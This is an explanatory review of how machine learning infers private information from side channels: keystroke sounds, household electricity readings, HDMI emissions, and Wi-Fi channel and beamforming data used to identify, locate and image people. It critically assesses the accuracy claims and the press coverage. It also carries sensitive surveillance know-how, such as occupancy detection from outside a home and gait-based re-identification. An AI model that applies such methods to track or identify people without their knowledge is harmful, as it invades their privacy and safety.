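# Inferring private information from radio, sound, electricity use and vibration with machine learning

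## What a side channel is and what machine learning adds

A side channel is a physical by-product of an activity or device that reveals information nobody meant to send. Keys click when someone types. A kettle raises a household's power draw, a display cable gives off weak radio waves, and a person crossing a room changes how Wi-Fi signals travel through it. Engineers have known since the Second World War that an outsider can infer the cause of such signals. For decades, this took a specialist who understood each signal well enough to write rules for reading it. Machine learning models now do much of this work by learning the link between signals and labels from examples. Many of the signals are ambient, meaning that the radio, sound, electrical load or vibration is already present in a place for some other reason.

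### What counts as a side channel

Equipment turns most of the energy it uses into heat or the symbols it is meant to transmit. In *Compromising emanations*, a study of computer displays, Kuhn (2003) explains that some of the remaining energy varies with the data inside the equipment. In *Systematic Classification of Side-Channel Attacks*, Spreitzer, Moonsamy and colleagues (2016) describe the general case using a target, a side channel and an attacker. The target is anything an outsider might want to know about. It affects the side channel as it operates, and the attacker observes the effect and infers the cause. A passive attacker only observes, while an active one also disturbs the device to make it leak or fail.

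Official usage is narrower. The glossary entry *Side-Channel Attack* from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) gives three definitions, all concerning leakage from a cryptosystem, meaning equipment that encrypts. A household's electricity use would not qualify, so research on people and homes needs the wider sense.

Even the wider sense of "side channel" excludes some ways of getting information. Someone who exploits a software bug to read a computer's memory has hacked the device and gets the data directly, not from a by-product. Spreitzer and colleagues also exclude information that a device already sends unencrypted, such as the names of familiar Wi-Fi networks that a phone broadcasts when it looks for a connection. A covert channel is different because two parties cooperate to pass a hidden message. A planted microphone isn't a side channel either, because it picks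 up conversation in the ordinary way, through the air. The same is true of a sensor in open use that reports what its owner installed it to report.

The same microphone can be a plain bug when it picks up speech and a side-channel receiver when it picks up the sounds of a machine, so the two can't be told apart by the instrument alone. *TEMPEST*, an internal history that the US National Security Agency wrote in 1972 and released in 2007, describes ordinary microphones that were probably planted to overhear conversations in code rooms but could also pick up the sounds of the cipher machines.

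A recording of someone typing is the easiest case to classify. Inferring text from the clicks uses a side channel, because the keystrokes go to the computer by cable or radio and the clicks are a by-product. This is true whether or not the microphone was permitted. On a video call, for example, people agree to transmit their voices, and the microphone also picks up the clicks.

A utility's meter reading is harder to classify as a side channel, because the meter exists to send it. *Residential Energy Monitoring and Computerized Surveillance via Utility Power Flows* (Hart, 1989) described a monitor that splits a building's total electricity use into the amounts used by individual appliances, which is called load disaggregation. An appliance that switches on or off produces a step in the total, and the size of the step helps to identify the appliance. In one test home, the record showed that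 an occupant routinely showered at noon. In another, it showed when somebody made the bed, because the bed was a heated water bed and its heater ran for shorter periods under blankets. The meter is meant to report the total for billing, and these details about the occupants are by-products of that total. Hart's monitor was meant for studies in which households knew about the device, which would make it a sensor in open use. But Hart doubted that a typical customer could understand how much detail they were agreeing to give away.

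The definition is hardest to apply to the router that reports motion. Wi-Fi sensing means inferring what is in a space from how it alters Wi-Fi signals. Much of it relies on channel state information (CSI), a receiver's measurement of how much the signal at each Wi-Fi frequency was weakened and delayed in transit. *A Tutorial-cum-Survey on Self-Supervised Learning for Wi-Fi Sensing* (2025) lists occupancy detection, activity recognition and health monitoring among the uses, and calls the approach privacy-preserving and non-intrusive. An owner who has turned on motion alerts is knowingly using the router as a sensor, but a visitor who doesn't know about the feature reveals the same information unintentionally. Whether a signal is a side channel can therefore depend on whose information it carries.

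### From a wartime laboratory to the open literature

Kuhn recounts that in the First World War, Allied field telephones used a single wire and returned the current through the ground, where German listeners picked up the conversations with amplifiers.

The history of TEMPEST proper begins at Bell Telephone during the Second World War. The US Army and Navy encrypted teleprinter messages with a Bell mixing device. A researcher testing one noticed that an instrument in a distant part of the laboratory registered a spike each time the machine stepped, and found that the spikes revealed the unencrypted message. The Army's Signal Corps doubted that this would work outside a laboratory. Bell's engineers then set up in a New York building about 80 feet from a Signal Corps code centre, recorded signals for about an hour, and three or four hours later produced about 75% of the plain text.

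Bell proposed shielding the machine, filtering its cables and masking its emissions with other signals. The Signal Corps rejected the modified machine, which trapped heat and was hard to maintain, and told commanders to control a zone about 100 feet across around their equipment. After the war, the knowledge was lost as people dispersed and files disappeared. The CIA rediscovered the leak in the same model of machine in 1951, and read plain text from a quarter of a mile down the signal line.

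According to NSA's account, most fixes in the following years fell short. Engineers altered teleprinters so that each character produced one spike instead of five, but the size of the spike varied with the character, so analysts could still read it. When the investigators turned to sound, they found that a sheet of paper between keyboard and microphone usually spoiled the recording, but ordinary soundproofing helped eavesdroppers by removing echoes. The agency gave the problem the cover name TEMPEST, which now refers to the US government's study and control of equipment emissions that reveal information.

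Little of this reached the public before the 1980s. Kuhn found a 1966 mention in the open literature, without technical detail, and a 1984 Swedish government booklet. In 1985, van Eck reported in *Electromagnetic Radiation from Video Display Units* that a normal television receiver with minor additions could show the contents of a computer screen about 50 metres away. This could also happen by accident. The Dutch radio authorities had received complaints from people whose televisions displayed information from a nearby travel agency.

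Cryptographers came to the subject by another route. In 1996, Kocher's *Timing Attacks on Implementations of Diffie-Hellman, RSA, DSS, and Other Systems* showed that the time a computer takes to perform operations with a secret key can reveal the key. *Side Channel Cryptanalysis of Product Ciphers* (2000) introduced side-channel cryptanalysis, and the vocabulary spread from there. Many attacks once called TEMPEST are now called "side-channel" attacks, according to a congressional research memorandum released by Senator Wyden's office (2026).

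### From a physical event to a prediction

Van Eck's method involved no learning. The radiation from a screen of that period happened to resemble a television broadcast, so a television could already do most of the decoding, but few leaks have an existing decoder.

In *Keyboard Acoustic Emanations* (2004), Asonov and Agrawal identified keys from the sound of typing with a neural network, a model made of many simple connected units whose settings adjust during training. Their experiment shows each step from physical event to inference. The event is a finger pressing a key, and the signal is the recorded click, which sounds to a human ear much like any other click. Raw recordings were too large for the networks of the time, so the researchers reduced each click to features, numbers that summarise a signal. They chose the strength of the different frequencies at the moment of contact. They gave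 each set of features a label, the key that the typist had pressed. After training on 100 clicks per key, the network could score 30 possible keys for a new click, and the key with the highest score was its prediction.

These methods work only if different events produce physically different signals. To find the source of the difference between keys, Asonov and Agrawal swapped two keys on the keyboard, and the network that identified keys by their sound then mistook each for the other. It had learned the keys' positions and hardly anything about the keys themselves. The likely cause was therefore the plate under the keys, which, like a drum, can sound different depending on where it is struck.

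Learning from labelled examples is called supervised learning, and the examples are the training data. An evaluation needs test data that was not used in training, because a model can score well on its training examples by memorising them.

### How researchers measure success

The network's first guess was right for 79% of 300 test clicks from the keyboard that had supplied the training data. Random guessing among 30 keys would be right about 3% of the time, so the clicks carry information about which key was pressed. Top-k accuracy counts an answer as correct if it is among the model's k best guesses. The network's top-3 accuracy was 88%, compared with 10% by chance.

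Accuracy fell sharply on a second keyboard. In an experiment with three keyboards of the same type, Asonov and Agrawal trained the network on one and tested it on another. Its first guess was right 28% of the time, more than eight times the rate expected by chance, and the correct key was among its top four guesses 52% of the time. This fall in accuracy when a model is used on people, devices or places absent from its training data is called a generalisation gap. The researchers thought the network might not be accurate enough to read ordinary text, but they considered it a significant help in guessing a password.

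Chance accuracy is easy to calculate here because the test contained ten clicks of every key. If one answer has a much higher base rate than the rest, meaning it is far more common, a model can look accurate by always giving that answer. Accuracy also requires a fixed list of answers, as in closed-set identification, where the model picks one member of a known group.

For longer stretches of text, researchers often use the character error rate (CER):

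CER = (S + D + I) / N

Here S is the number of wrong characters in the recovered text, D the number missing, I the number added and N the length of the original. A lower rate is better, and it can exceed 100% if the output contains enough extra characters.

Any such figure depends on a threat model, which states what an adversary is assumed to know, own and be able to reach. *Deep-TEMPEST* (Fernández, Martínez and colleagues, 2024) studies van Eck's problem for HDMI, the common digital link between computers and screens. In its stated threat model, the adversary has a laptop and commercially available radio equipment, and either works unseen from behind a wall or hides a small antenna near the cable. The team's recordings correspond to the hidden antenna, so the reported error rates should not be taken as evidence about reading a screen through a wall.

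### From hand-built rules to learned features

Hart's monitor shows what an expert could do largely by hand, using a few features he understood in advance, chiefly the size of each power step and the rhythm with which an appliance cycled. In three test homes, the prototype reported 75% to 90% of the on and off events of the appliances it had identified. It could not detect appliances with low or continuously varying power, because they produced no clear step.

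In early machine learning, people chose the features, and their choice mattered a great deal. In *Keyboard Acoustic Emanations Revisited*, Zhuang, Zhou and Tygar (2005) replaced plain frequency strengths with features borrowed from speech recognition, and keystroke recognition improved with every type of model they tried. A simple linear model did better than a neural network on new test data.

The HDMI study measured more directly the effect of information that a hand-built processing step can discard. Earlier systems usually kept the strength of the radio signal and discarded its phase, the position of the wave within its cycle. Fernández and colleagues trained one network on strength alone and another on both strength and phase. Including phase cut the error rate from 43.6% to 35.3%.

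| Processing or training | Test signals | Character error rate |
|---|---|---|
| Conventional processing, no learned model | Real | 92.2% |
| Training on simulations only | Simulated | 29.5% |
| Training on simulations only | Real | 49.4% |
| Training on real recordings, strength only | Real | 43.6% |
| Training on real recordings, strength and phase | Real | 35.3% |
| Training on simulations, then real recordings | Real | 29.8% |

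The drop from 92.2% is large, but the team calculated the rates by running text-recognition software on the original and recovered images and comparing the results. A person might read more than the software from either kind of recovered image. The method also still relied on expert analysis, because the best result in the table depended on simulations based on a mathematical description of how HDMI signals leak. In one example, the error rate rose to 50% with a screen resolution absent from the training data.

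Labels are also hard to obtain, and needing them affects the threat model. Zhuang and colleagues pointed out that an adversary who needs labelled clicks must find out what the victim typed, perhaps with a camera, and a camera with a view of the keyboard makes the sound recording unnecessary. They instead grouped similar clicks without labels and used the statistics of English to work out which letters the groups stood for, much as a codebreaker solves a simple substitution cipher. The method recovered up to 96% of characters from a ten-minute recording of English typing. The adversary needed only the recording, though the typist, keyboard and recording conditions still had to stay the same.

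There, English spelling and grammar took the place of the missing labels. Wi-Fi signals have no spelling or grammar to rely on, so researchers have turned to self-supervised learning, which trains a model on raw data without human-supplied labels. In *CSI-JEPA*, Luo and Li (2026) hide parts of a CSI recording and train a model to predict a summary of the hidden parts from the rest. The learned features then stay fixed, and small add-on models adapt them to particular tasks. Luo and Li chose this approach because unlabelled Wi-Fi data is abundant while labels are costly to collect, and they tested it on seven tasks.

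Such training does not remove the generalisation gap. *Scale What Counts, Mask What Matters* (2025) pooled 14 Wi-Fi datasets from different devices and environments. Performance in unseen settings rose log-linearly with the amount of data, so each doubling of the data brought roughly the same gain. Larger models helped only marginally, and the study identifies the diversity of the data as the main bottleneck. *Enabling Versatile Human Sensing through Wi-Fi Beamforming Feedback* (2026) cites an evaluation showing that the value of self-supervised training depends partly on how much the pretraining data differ from the data for the later task. At least with the datasets available so far, recordings from more homes, devices and people seem likely to extend these inferences further than a bigger model would.

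## Recognising a person from radio signals

Wi-Fi signals can carry enough information to tell people apart. But "identifying" someone can mean four different tasks, which news reports often treat as the same. The example of a visitor walking past a café with a Wi-Fi network shows how they differ.

Verification checks a claimed identity. If the visitor claimed to be a particular employee, the system would compare the new recording with that employee's stored one and accept or reject the claim. Closed-set identification picks one person from a known group. The café would need recordings of all its staff, and the model would choose which of them had just come in. A stranger would still get an employee's name, because the model can only choose among employees. Re-identification links two recordings of the same person. The system might find that this week's visitor also came last week, even if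 nobody at the café ever learns who they are. Naming attaches a real-world identity to a recording. It requires information from elsewhere, such as a card payment made at the same moment, because the radio signal doesn't contain a name.

In *Is your WiFi spying on you?*, Dumé (2025) quotes Julian Todt, a researcher at the Karlsruhe Institute of Technology in Germany, who says that someone who regularly walks past a café could later be recognised by authorities or companies without ever noticing. In *BFId*, Todt, Morsbach and Strufe (2025) count such recognition as a harm even if the person is never named. They compare it to recognising the same person on the bus to work every day without knowing their name. In their example, an oppressive state records people who pass a coffee shop on the way to a protest, and its militia, which does not need their names, later waits for them when they are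 out on an ordinary walk.

*WhoFi* (Avola, Emam and colleagues, 2025) describes a re-identification system. Its network turns each CSI recording into a short list of numbers, called a signature. Training makes signatures of the same person more alike and those of different people less alike. The system then ranks stored signatures by their similarity to a new one. In a test on 14 people, who took short walks in a T-shirt, then with a coat, then with a coat and a backpack, the closest match was the right person 95.5% of the time. The 546 training and 294 test recordings work out at exactly 39 and 21 per person, so the network had probably trained on everyone in the test, and recognising a new visitor from one earlier visit would be harder.

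### How a body changes a Wi-Fi signal

A Wi-Fi signal reaches a receiver along many paths. Some of it travels straight there, and some bounces off walls, floors and furniture and arrives later and weaker. A person in the room absorbs, reflects and bends the waves, so the mix at the receiver changes as the person moves. Wi-Fi also divides its data among many slightly different frequencies, and a body affects each a little differently. Todt and colleagues compare this to a prism's effect on different colours of light. A single step can therefore change dozens or hundreds of measurements at once.

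Most studies rely on gait, the way a person walks, because moving limbs produce a pattern in the signal over time. Height, build and walking speed may also affect the signal. Researchers don't yet know exactly how gait affects the measurements, or how much a trained model relies on it.

Receivers measure the changes in order to correct for them. Each transmission begins with a fixed pattern that both devices know in advance. The receiver compares the pattern that arrived with the one it expected and, leaving noise aside, calculates for each frequency k:

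H_k = Y_k / X_k

Here X is the known transmitted pattern, Y is the received signal, and H is the CSI, a complex number whose magnitude shows how much the signal weakened and whose angle shows how far its phase shifted. Successive transmissions produce a series of these values, and someone walking through the room alters the series.

Beamforming feedback information (BFI) is a set of angles that a Wi-Fi device sends to a router so that the router can aim its signal at the device. Routers with several antennas have been able to aim this way since the Wi-Fi 5 standard. The router sends a test packet, and each connected device measures the CSI, works out how the router should aim and compresses the answer into the angles. Anyone who disturbs the signal between the router and the device also changes the angles.

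An outsider can obtain BFI more easily than CSI. Network hardware handles CSI internally, and extracting it requires modified software that exists for only a few models. Devices send BFI over the air unencrypted, so ordinary equipment within range can record it without the network's password. Encrypting it would require a change to the Wi-Fi standard. Todt and colleagues cite a 2023 estimate that fewer than 6% of Wi-Fi devices in use allowed CSI extraction, while more than half supported BFI.

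CSI describes the path from the router to the eavesdropper's own receiver, so each viewpoint needs another receiver in the right place. BFI describes the paths from the router to all the connected devices, and one receiver can collect the reports that those devices send. The person being observed doesn't have to carry a device, because other people's phones and laptops send these reports.

BFI is a borderline case of a side channel because devices send the angles openly. But the trace a passer-by leaves in them is a by-product, like the trace of a noon shower in Hart's meter readings.

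### The Karlsruhe experiment

*BFId* was the first study to identify people from beamforming feedback information (BFI). Todt and colleagues recruited 197 people from a student panel, with an average age of 23, and recorded them in November 2024. They warned participants in the information sheet that the recordings would contain biometric data, which European law treats as a special category.

Each participant walked back and forth through a room 20 times at their normal pace, for a total of 40 walks. They also made 20 walks in each of four other styles: fast, with a backpack, carrying a crate of bottles, and through a turnstile. The equipment recorded BFI and CSI simultaneously from four viewpoints. One signal path ran along the walking route, two crossed it at different heights, and one ended in the next room. Because of technical faults, only 161 people had usable BFI and 170 had usable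 CSI.

The team deliberately kept its model simple to find the least that an adversary with no radio expertise could achieve. It used a recurrent neural network, which reads a sequence step by step and so can handle walks of different lengths. The only preparation was to put the measurements on a common scale. The team trained the network on 80% of the normal walks and tested it on the other 20%, repeating the experiment with five different splits of the data.

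The network identified the right person in 99.5% of the test walks using BFI and 82.4% using CSI. Random guessing would be right about 0.6% of the time.

The researchers had expected CSI to do slightly better, because devices lose detail when they compress CSI into BFI and the equipment recorded only about 10 BFI reports per second, compared with 285 CSI measurements. One possible explanation for the result is that the compression removes noise. Another is that each BFI report described the room more finely, since it contained 740 numbers, against 212 in each CSI measurement.

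The simple model probably explains much of the gap between CSI and BFI. For *MultiGait*, Todt, Dissert and colleagues (2026) recorded 199 people with eight kinds of sensor, including cameras, and tested recognition methods designed for each. Within a single recording session, at least one method exceeded 99% accuracy with CSI, as BFId's method did with BFI. BFI's more lasting advantage may be that it is easy to collect.

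The model also needed fewer training examples with BFI than with CSI. When Todt and colleagues trained it on only 20% of the walks, or about eight per person, accuracy stayed above 90% with BFI but fell as low as 28% with CSI. Accuracy with BFI also changed little when they discarded many of the reports from each walk. This matters because an everyday Wi-Fi network might produce fewer reports than the team's, where they had tuned the traffic to produce as many as possible.

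### Different walks, different viewpoints and an empty room

The next test used networks trained only on normal walking. With CSI, they identified the person in 50% to 60% of the walks with a backpack or crate, but in only about 10% of the fast walks and those through the turnstile, which change leg movement more. With BFI, accuracy also fell more for fast walking and the turnstile than for the backpack and crate, but the drop was much smaller than with CSI, and the team could still identify people reliably in every style.

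Recognition worked well from all four viewpoints when the training and test walks were recorded from the same one. BFI accuracy was only slightly lower from the viewpoint in the next room. But a network trained on the main viewpoint, along the walking route, had an accuracy below 5% on recordings from any of the others. The highest accuracy with mismatched viewpoints was just over 25%, using BFI from two viewpoints in the same spot but at different heights.

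The researchers had predicted this failure. A body affects each signal path differently, so what a network learns about one path may not apply to another. Dumé reports nearly 100% accuracy "regardless of the recording angle", but this holds only if the network has trained on recordings from that angle. The network might therefore fail to recognise the café visitor if this week's reports come from a laptop at a different table.

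An accuracy of 99.5% among 161 people could also mean that the network had learned to recognise something other than the people. Each participant's walks were all recorded in one session, so the network could have matched them by a slow drift in the room or equipment. To test this, the team gave the trained network 45-second recordings of the empty room from just before participants entered. If drift explained the result, the network's top two answers should have included the people recorded before and after. Its top-2 accuracy was 2.3%, little or no better than guessing.

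This control makes it unlikely that the network recognised the session from the room itself. It can't rule out features that are present only when the person is, such as the shoes they wore that day, because the empty room doesn't contain them.

### Earlier methods on larger groups

Before *BFId*, most evidence came from small groups. Only one of the 24 earlier CSI studies that Todt and colleagues list tried to distinguish more than 50 people, and its accuracy did not exceed 90%. The task gets harder as the group grows, so the team rebuilt three earlier methods and ran them on random groups from its own CSI recordings, from six people up to the full set.

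| Method | People in original study | Original accuracy | Accuracy in the re-run, same group size |
|---|---|---|---|
| LW-WiID | 50 | 99.7% | 100.0% |
| CAUTION | 15 | 88.9% | 80.3% |
| FreeSense | 6 | 88.9% | 69.1% |

Todt and colleagues say that the methods attained their published accuracies, but CAUTION fell short by about 9 percentage points and FreeSense by about 20. However, FreeSense's results varied widely between groups of six.

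The methods also differed in how well they worked with larger groups. LW-WiID, which prepares the signal in a way designed for CSI, was still very accurate on the full set and beat the team's own network on the same data. CAUTION was about as accurate as that network on the full set. FreeSense, an early method without deep learning, became much less accurate as the group grew. A method's accuracy with six or 15 people is therefore a poor guide to its accuracy with 170.

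### People who stand still

A person's body alters the radio signal even when they stand still and reveal no gait. In *Transformer-Based Person Identification via Wi-Fi CSI Amplitude and Phase Perturbations*, Avola, Bernardini and colleagues (2025) reported 99.82% accuracy in identifying six people who stood between two inexpensive Wi-Fi devices. Each person faced six directions, for two and a half minutes per direction, and the room stayed unchanged throughout.

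The test was easy because the network was trained on the first 70% of each recording and tested on the last 20%, so it only had to recognise someone still standing in the same place seconds later. A basic network that averaged each one-second sample, and so ignored any change within it, also reached 94%. Fixed differences in build or stance may explain much of the result.

*ARGUS* (Bhatia, Kocheta and colleagues, 2026) used a stricter test and a much larger group, 154 people recorded in one small room. Each person made 17 one-minute recordings in different positions or activities, 14 of them static, and the researchers never split a recording between training and testing. Their network picked the right person 78.9% of the time from six seconds of CSI and 84.9% from a full minute. With a full minute, its top five answers included the right person 99.3% of the time.

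In the six-second test, 61.9% of the wrong answers were people whose participant numbers neighboured the correct one, compared with about 1.3% if the answers had been shuffled at random. Bhatia and colleagues suggest that this may reflect the order of collection, the structure of the sessions or similarities between participants. If people with neighbouring numbers came in one after another, some of the accuracy may have come from the state of the room or equipment at the time. The empty-room control in Karlsruhe was designed to detect this problem.

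The same study also withheld 31 of the 154 people from training to test whether the network's confidence could distinguish strangers from known people. If one known person and one stranger were picked at random, the network would be more confident about the known person about 75% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. A stricter confidence threshold rejected more strangers but also more known people. Bhatia and colleagues conclude that the system isn't reliable enough to control a door on its own and is better suited to drawing up a shortlist.

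A change of room caused a larger drop. On a second dataset, with six known people in three rooms, the system averaged 95.1% accuracy when it was trained on recordings from the same room. A recording counted as correct only if the system was right about whether each of the six people was present. After training on two rooms, it got only 14% to 28% of recordings from the third room right. Accuracy recovered to between 82% and 93% when the researchers added a quarter of the third room's training recordings. A system that has learned to recognise someone in one café would probably need new recordings of known people to work in another.

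### Strangers and return visits

Much of the coverage of *BFId* left out that the network had trained on recordings of everyone it identified. Gizmodo's *Researchers Issue Warning About Tech That Could Turn Every Router* omitted this, though it gave the 99.5% figure and added that a trained model needs only seconds to identify someone. Tom's Hardware's *Researchers identify people through ordinary Wi-Fi routers with 99.5% accuracy* also omitted it, and wrongly stated that the BFI and CSI results came from the same 170 people. Chebet's *How everyday WiFi Routers can now secretly track and identify people* (2026) described hackers or governments tracking people without permission, with near 100% accuracy.

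The network could only identify someone as one of 161 people, all of whom had already walked through the same room dozens of times, so the experiment did not show that a router can identify strangers. Proton, a company that sells privacy software, makes the same point in *WiFi Can See You, No Camera Required* (2026): "we aren't talking about ID-ing strangers on the fly."

The network in the experiment identified a participant from a series of numbers and produced no image, so the comparison with a camera can also mislead. Gizmodo quotes Thorsten Strufe, who co-wrote the study, as saying that radio waves can create an image of people much as light does in a normal camera.

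The method needs earlier recordings of a person, but Todt and colleagues argue that the adversary can make these, so people who aren't already in a database may also be at risk. Their threat model assumes that the adversary has continuous access to a device within range of the network and only occasionally knows who is passing. A phone's network identifier could provide that knowledge on days when its owner carries it. The system might then recognise the owner on a day when they left the phone at home, as civil rights organisations often advise protesters to do.

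This answer is good in principle, because a café that recorded everyone who passed could recognise them again without knowing their names. According to Dumé, Todt also concedes that security services and criminals have much simpler ways to track people, such as CCTV, but points out that wireless networks are invisible and raise no suspicion.

*BFId* provides only limited evidence that such linking would work in practice. All the recordings of a participant came from one session of up to an hour, so the study did not test recognition on a return visit. The researchers list long-term robustness as an open question, along with the effects of moving objects and other Wi-Fi networks. They also asked participants not to wear baggy clothes, skirts, dresses or heels, so that clothing would not hide their gait. They acknowledge that this may have inflated the accuracy, although similar clothing could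 also have made people harder to tell apart.

The network also had no way to classify someone as unknown. Most people who pass a café would be new to the system, and even a small error rate produces many false matches in a large crowd.

*MultiGait* tested return visits. After the first session in November 2024, 64 of the 199 participants came back in February or March 2025, and 28 of them came both times. Todt and colleagues tested recognition methods on the second session after training them on the others, so the training data included no recordings from the test day. They report that existing methods generalised poorly from one session to another. They tried extra tuning on five combinations of sensor and method, but it helped only with radar, where accuracy stayed below 10%. Neither study covers the visitor who returns to the café after a week, because the recordings in *BFId* were at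 most an hour apart and those in *MultiGait* were weeks or months apart.

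## Presence and activity from Wi-Fi and electricity use

Detecting whether anyone is in a building takes less information than recognising a particular person. Researchers have worked on using Wi-Fi to infer this and, in rough order of increasing detail, how many people are there, what they are doing, their posture and what the room looks like. Electricity readings reveal less about bodies and more about routines, such as when a household cooks, washes or charges a car. In Sacramento, California, a utility and the police treated high electricity use as a sign of crime for about a decade, until a court stopped them in November 2025.

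### Whether anyone is home

Xiao, Chen and colleagues, in *Lend Me Your Beam*, a paper from the 2025 Network and Distributed System Security Symposium, tested whether someone outside a home could tell if it was occupied. Their method, LeakyBeam, uses BFI, the unencrypted channel reports that connected devices send to a router. When someone measures the Wi-Fi signal directly from outdoors, the wall weakens it and passers-by can disturb it. A BFI report contains a measurement that a device made indoors and sent as digital data, so if the report arrives intact, its contents are the same across the street as beside the router.

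LeakyBeam counts a home as occupied if it detects either of two effects in the reports. A moving person makes the strength values fluctuate. A person sitting still barely changes them, but breathing shifts the phase values slightly and regularly. The method needs no training recordings from the home, which an outsider would struggle to obtain.

The team tested eight routers in three environments, with the connected device in three places in each, and eight volunteers acted as occupants. For every router and layout, they collected 54 half-minute samples, a third with nobody present, a third with someone moving, and a third with someone keeping still. LeakyBeam correctly classified 82.7% of the occupied samples and 96.7% of the empty ones. With movement alone, the figures were 57.9% and 99.7%. Checking for breathing as well therefore detected many people whom the movement test missed, but it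 also caused a few more false alarms.

How far a burglar could trust an "empty" result also depends on how often the home is empty. Suppose someone is home in 75 of 100 half-minute samples. At the reported rates, about 13 of those 75 would look empty, as would 24 of the other 25, so about a third of the "empty" results would be wrong. Watching for longer would help unless the same cause, such as an occupant asleep far from any connected device, kept producing the same mistake. In one test, LeakyBeam detected a walking person up to 7 metres from the device. It detected a sitting person 86.7% of the time at 4 metres.

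The paper's abstract gives the 82.7% and 96.7% rates for a distance of 20 metres, but the team tested the effect of distance separately, with one router. In that test, balanced accuracy (the average of the two rates) was about 88.3% at 20 metres. It fell sharply at 25 metres, where the receiver no longer picked up the reports. An earlier method that measures CSI from outside reached only 68.3% right beside the home and was close to chance from 5 metres away. The comparison somewhat exaggerates BFI's advantage, because the earlier method can detect people only when they move.

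LeakyBeam does not distinguish one occupant from several. Counting people is harder than detecting them because their effects on the signal overlap. *WiFi-JEPA* (2026), a study of body pose, describes a known limitation that accuracy falls when several people are present, because it is hard to work out which person affected which part of the signal.

Xiao and colleagues also made a preliminary attempt to locate an occupant. They put one connected device in each of five rooms of a large two-storey building and followed one person for ten minutes. They inferred which room the person was in from the device with the strongest signs of someone nearby. An outsider would first have to find out where each device was. The method can also register a moving machine, such as a robot vacuum cleaner, as a person.

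### Activities and body pose

Activity recognition usually means choosing from a fixed list, such as walking, sitting down or waving. As in closed-set identification, an activity that isn't on the list still gets a label from it.

*WiFi2Cap* (2026) aims to describe actions in sentences instead. One model learns to connect images with text, and a second then learns to match Wi-Fi measurements to what the first learned. The paper calls free-form description from Wi-Fi largely unexplored. A fluent sentence could contain more detail than the signal supports, because a language model can add details that usually accompany an action.

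Pose estimation gives the positions of a person's joints in three dimensions. Researchers usually report the mean per-joint position error (MPJPE), the average distance between where the model puts each joint and where it really was:

MPJPE = (1/J) × Σ ‖p̂_j − p_j‖

Here J is the number of joints, p̂_j the predicted position of joint j and p_j its true position.

*RePos* (Hou and Ohtsuki, 2026) reported an error of 86.9 mm, about the width of a palm, when the model had trained in the same room. This was the best result so far on that dataset. *WiFlow* (2026) reported an error of 7 mm, with 97.25% of joints close to their true positions, but it used its authors' own recordings, so the two errors aren't directly comparable.

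Errors are much larger in a room that was not in the training data. Hou and Ohtsuki also used MM-Fi, a public dataset of 40 people performing 27 activities in four rooms. They trained a model on three rooms and tested it on the fourth, where the error was between 254 and 296 mm, depending on the set of activities. Some of the increase may come from the change of dataset.

The model estimates the arrangement of the body around the pelvis separately from the position of the pelvis in the room. When Hou and Ohtsuki lined up each predicted figure with the real one to compare body shapes alone, the remaining error was about 100 mm. The error in the position of the pelvis was 203 to 261 mm. In the test that covered all the activities, the average true position in the fourth room was 278 mm from the average in the training rooms, but the average predicted position moved only 13 mm, so the model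 was mostly repeating where people had stood during training.

Posture therefore seems to carry over to a new room better than location does. But people in MM-Fi stood in nearly the same place throughout, so these results are weak evidence about people who move freely around a home. *WiFi-JEPA*, which uses self-supervised learning, also had an average error that varied greatly between unseen rooms, at 248 mm in an office, 296 mm in a corridor and 428 mm in a classroom.

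A small amount of data from the new room can reduce the error. When Hou and Ohtsuki gave their model labelled recordings of one person in the fourth room, its error for nine other people there fell from 291 to 243 mm. The errors of four earlier methods fell further, from 339–388 mm to 244–254 mm. Someone who can make labelled recordings in the target room can therefore get much of the benefit of the more elaborate design from a simpler method. But the labels came from an infrared camera system, which an outsider would be unlikely to have in someone else's home.

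### Pictures of a room

A picture of a room inferred from Wi-Fi can contain a great deal that did not come from the signal, even though it seems to be the most detailed inference of all. Ramesh and Nishio (2025), in *High-resolution efficient image generation from WiFi CSI*, used Stable Diffusion, a publicly available diffusion model. It creates an image by starting from random noise and removing the noise in steps, usually guided by a written description. It works on a compressed version of the image, which a decoder then turns into a full picture.

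Ramesh and Nishio trained a small network to predict the compressed version of a camera image from Wi-Fi measurements (CSI). The network learned from pairs of measurements and images recorded at the same moment. After training, the system needed only the measurements. The image generator could then refine the result according to a text prompt.

In the main test, one person walked back and forth in a small room for 25 minutes while a camera and two Wi-Fi devices recorded, producing 15,000 pairs of images and Wi-Fi measurements. The researchers used 80% of the pairs for training and 10% for the final test, so the test images showed the same person and room as the training images. The network could learn the appearance of the walls and furniture from the training images, so it mainly had to infer the person's position and the direction they were facing from each new Wi-Fi measurement.

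The pictures lose faces, fine textures and writing because the compressed version that the network predicts is too coarse to hold them. A text prompt can add such details, and different prompts can produce different pictures from the same Wi-Fi measurement. A sharp face in one of these pictures would therefore come from the image generator and the prompt. Ramesh and Nishio present the loss of detail as a privacy benefit. They warn that earlier systems, which trained directly on full images, can reproduce real facial features from the camera images used in training because they fit those images so closely.

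The image quality measurements also show that a realistic picture isn't necessarily accurate. Ramesh and Nishio compared their system with a simpler network that predicted each pixel directly. On recordings of two people making arm movements, the simpler network was slightly more accurate pixel by pixel, with an error of 7.15 compared with 7.87. But its images were less realistic as a group. It scored 48, compared with 28 for their system, on a standard measure of how closely a set of generated images resembles a set of real ones, where lower is better. They switched off the image generator's refinement step for this comparison. With refinement, a picture could look more convincing without containing any more information from the Wi-Fi signal.

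The same problem also occurs in ptychography, a technique that reconstructs images from scattered waves. In *Position-Blind Ptychography* (2025), the learned model mostly determined the image when the measurements contained little information. In the noisiest test, it added rectangular shapes like buildings and smoothed away detail around the eyes because its training had made such features likely, and the finished image does not show which parts came from the model.

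In a stricter test of Wi-Fi imaging, researchers would move the furniture or bring in a different person after training. If the generated images showed these changes correctly, that information would have to come from the signal. Until researchers run such tests, the *High-resolution efficient image generation* results are best understood as good evidence that Wi-Fi can reveal a person's position and orientation in a familiar room, but not that a router can photograph an unfamiliar one.

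### Why the reading interval matters

Electricity readings have a similar problem, because a model has to recover many causes from one total. Load disaggregation, the technique behind Hart's monitor, treats a home's power use as a sum:

x(t) = a₁(t) + a₂(t) + … + a_N(t) + ε(t)

Here x(t) is the total at time t, each a(t) is the power used by one of N appliances, and ε(t) is measurement error. The meter records only x(t), and many combinations of appliances could produce the same total. A model chooses between them using patterns such as how much power an appliance draws, how long it runs and when people tend to use it.

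How much of this pattern survives depends on the reading interval. Take a 2,000-watt kettle that runs for three minutes. With a reading every 8 seconds, it appears as a block of about 22 readings, each 2,000 watts above the rest of the household's use. A 15-minute reading spreads the same energy over the whole interval:

2,000 W × (3 min ÷ 15 min) = 400 W

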